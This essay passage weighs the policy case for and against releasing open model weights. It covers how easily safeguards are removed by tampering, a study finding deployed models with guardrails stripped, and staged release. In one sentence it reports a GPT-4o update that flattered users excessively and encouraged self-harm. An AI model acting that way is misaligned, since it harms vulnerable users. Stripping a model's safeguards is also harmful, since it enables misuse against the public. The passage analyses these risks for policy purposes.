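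Much of the disagreement depends on the kind of harm. If 1,000 equally active people want to use a model for fraud and a safeguard deters 900 of them, it prevents 90% of the fraud. A catastrophe takes only one successful attacker, so the remaining risk depends on which attackers are left. Suppose each of the 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Deterring 900 cuts the chance of at least one catastrophe from 9.5% to 1.0%. Now suppose ten of them are experts with a 1 in 100 chance each, and the other 990 have a 1 in 100,000 chance each. A safeguard that deters all 990 but none of the experts cuts the overall chance only from 10.5% to 9.6%.

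The second case is probably closer to the truth for tampering, since the people who can cause the most harm are also likely to have the skill and money to remove a safeguard. The argument for making safeguards harder to remove is stronger if the main fear is that a model will turn novices into capable attackers, which is what OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes. But this difficulty stops novices only until someone publishes an altered copy. A safeguard's value therefore depends partly on how well hosting sites find and remove such copies, and Casper and colleagues note that sites struggle to do this with models that break their rules.

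People already use altered models. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied publicly reachable installations of open models for 293 days and found hundreds with their guardrails explicitly removed, according to Newsmax. The researchers could read the operators' instructions in about a quarter of the installations, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. These figures concern everyday misuse and provide little evidence about catastrophic harm.

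*Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. It does provide some evidence about past models, but much less about more capable ones.

Supporters of open weights argue that withholding them also has drawbacks. Casper and colleagues list innovation, wider access and safety research among the benefits of openness. They point to DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study a model near the frontier. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026 about the defensive benefits of open models, and that Hugging Face has used such models for defence. Organisations can run these models on their own machines and adapt them, including for security work that a closed provider might block.

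Governments and companies have not settled the matter either. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act if needed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which summarises that report, says Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face favour open ones. These positions are not fixed. OpenAI published gpt-oss, and Meta had turned to closed models before it released Muse Glimmer.

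A tampering test can show which part of the disagreement applies to a particular model, though not how much research or defensive value justifies a given risk. If the model stays well below the danger threshold after a strong attempt to maximise its abilities, the developer can decide based on the benefits. If it crosses the threshold, a safeguard that costs $100 to remove is a weak reason to publish, because publication can't be undone. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend research on staged release, which gives a limited group access first so the developer can act on a bad result before anyone can download the weights.
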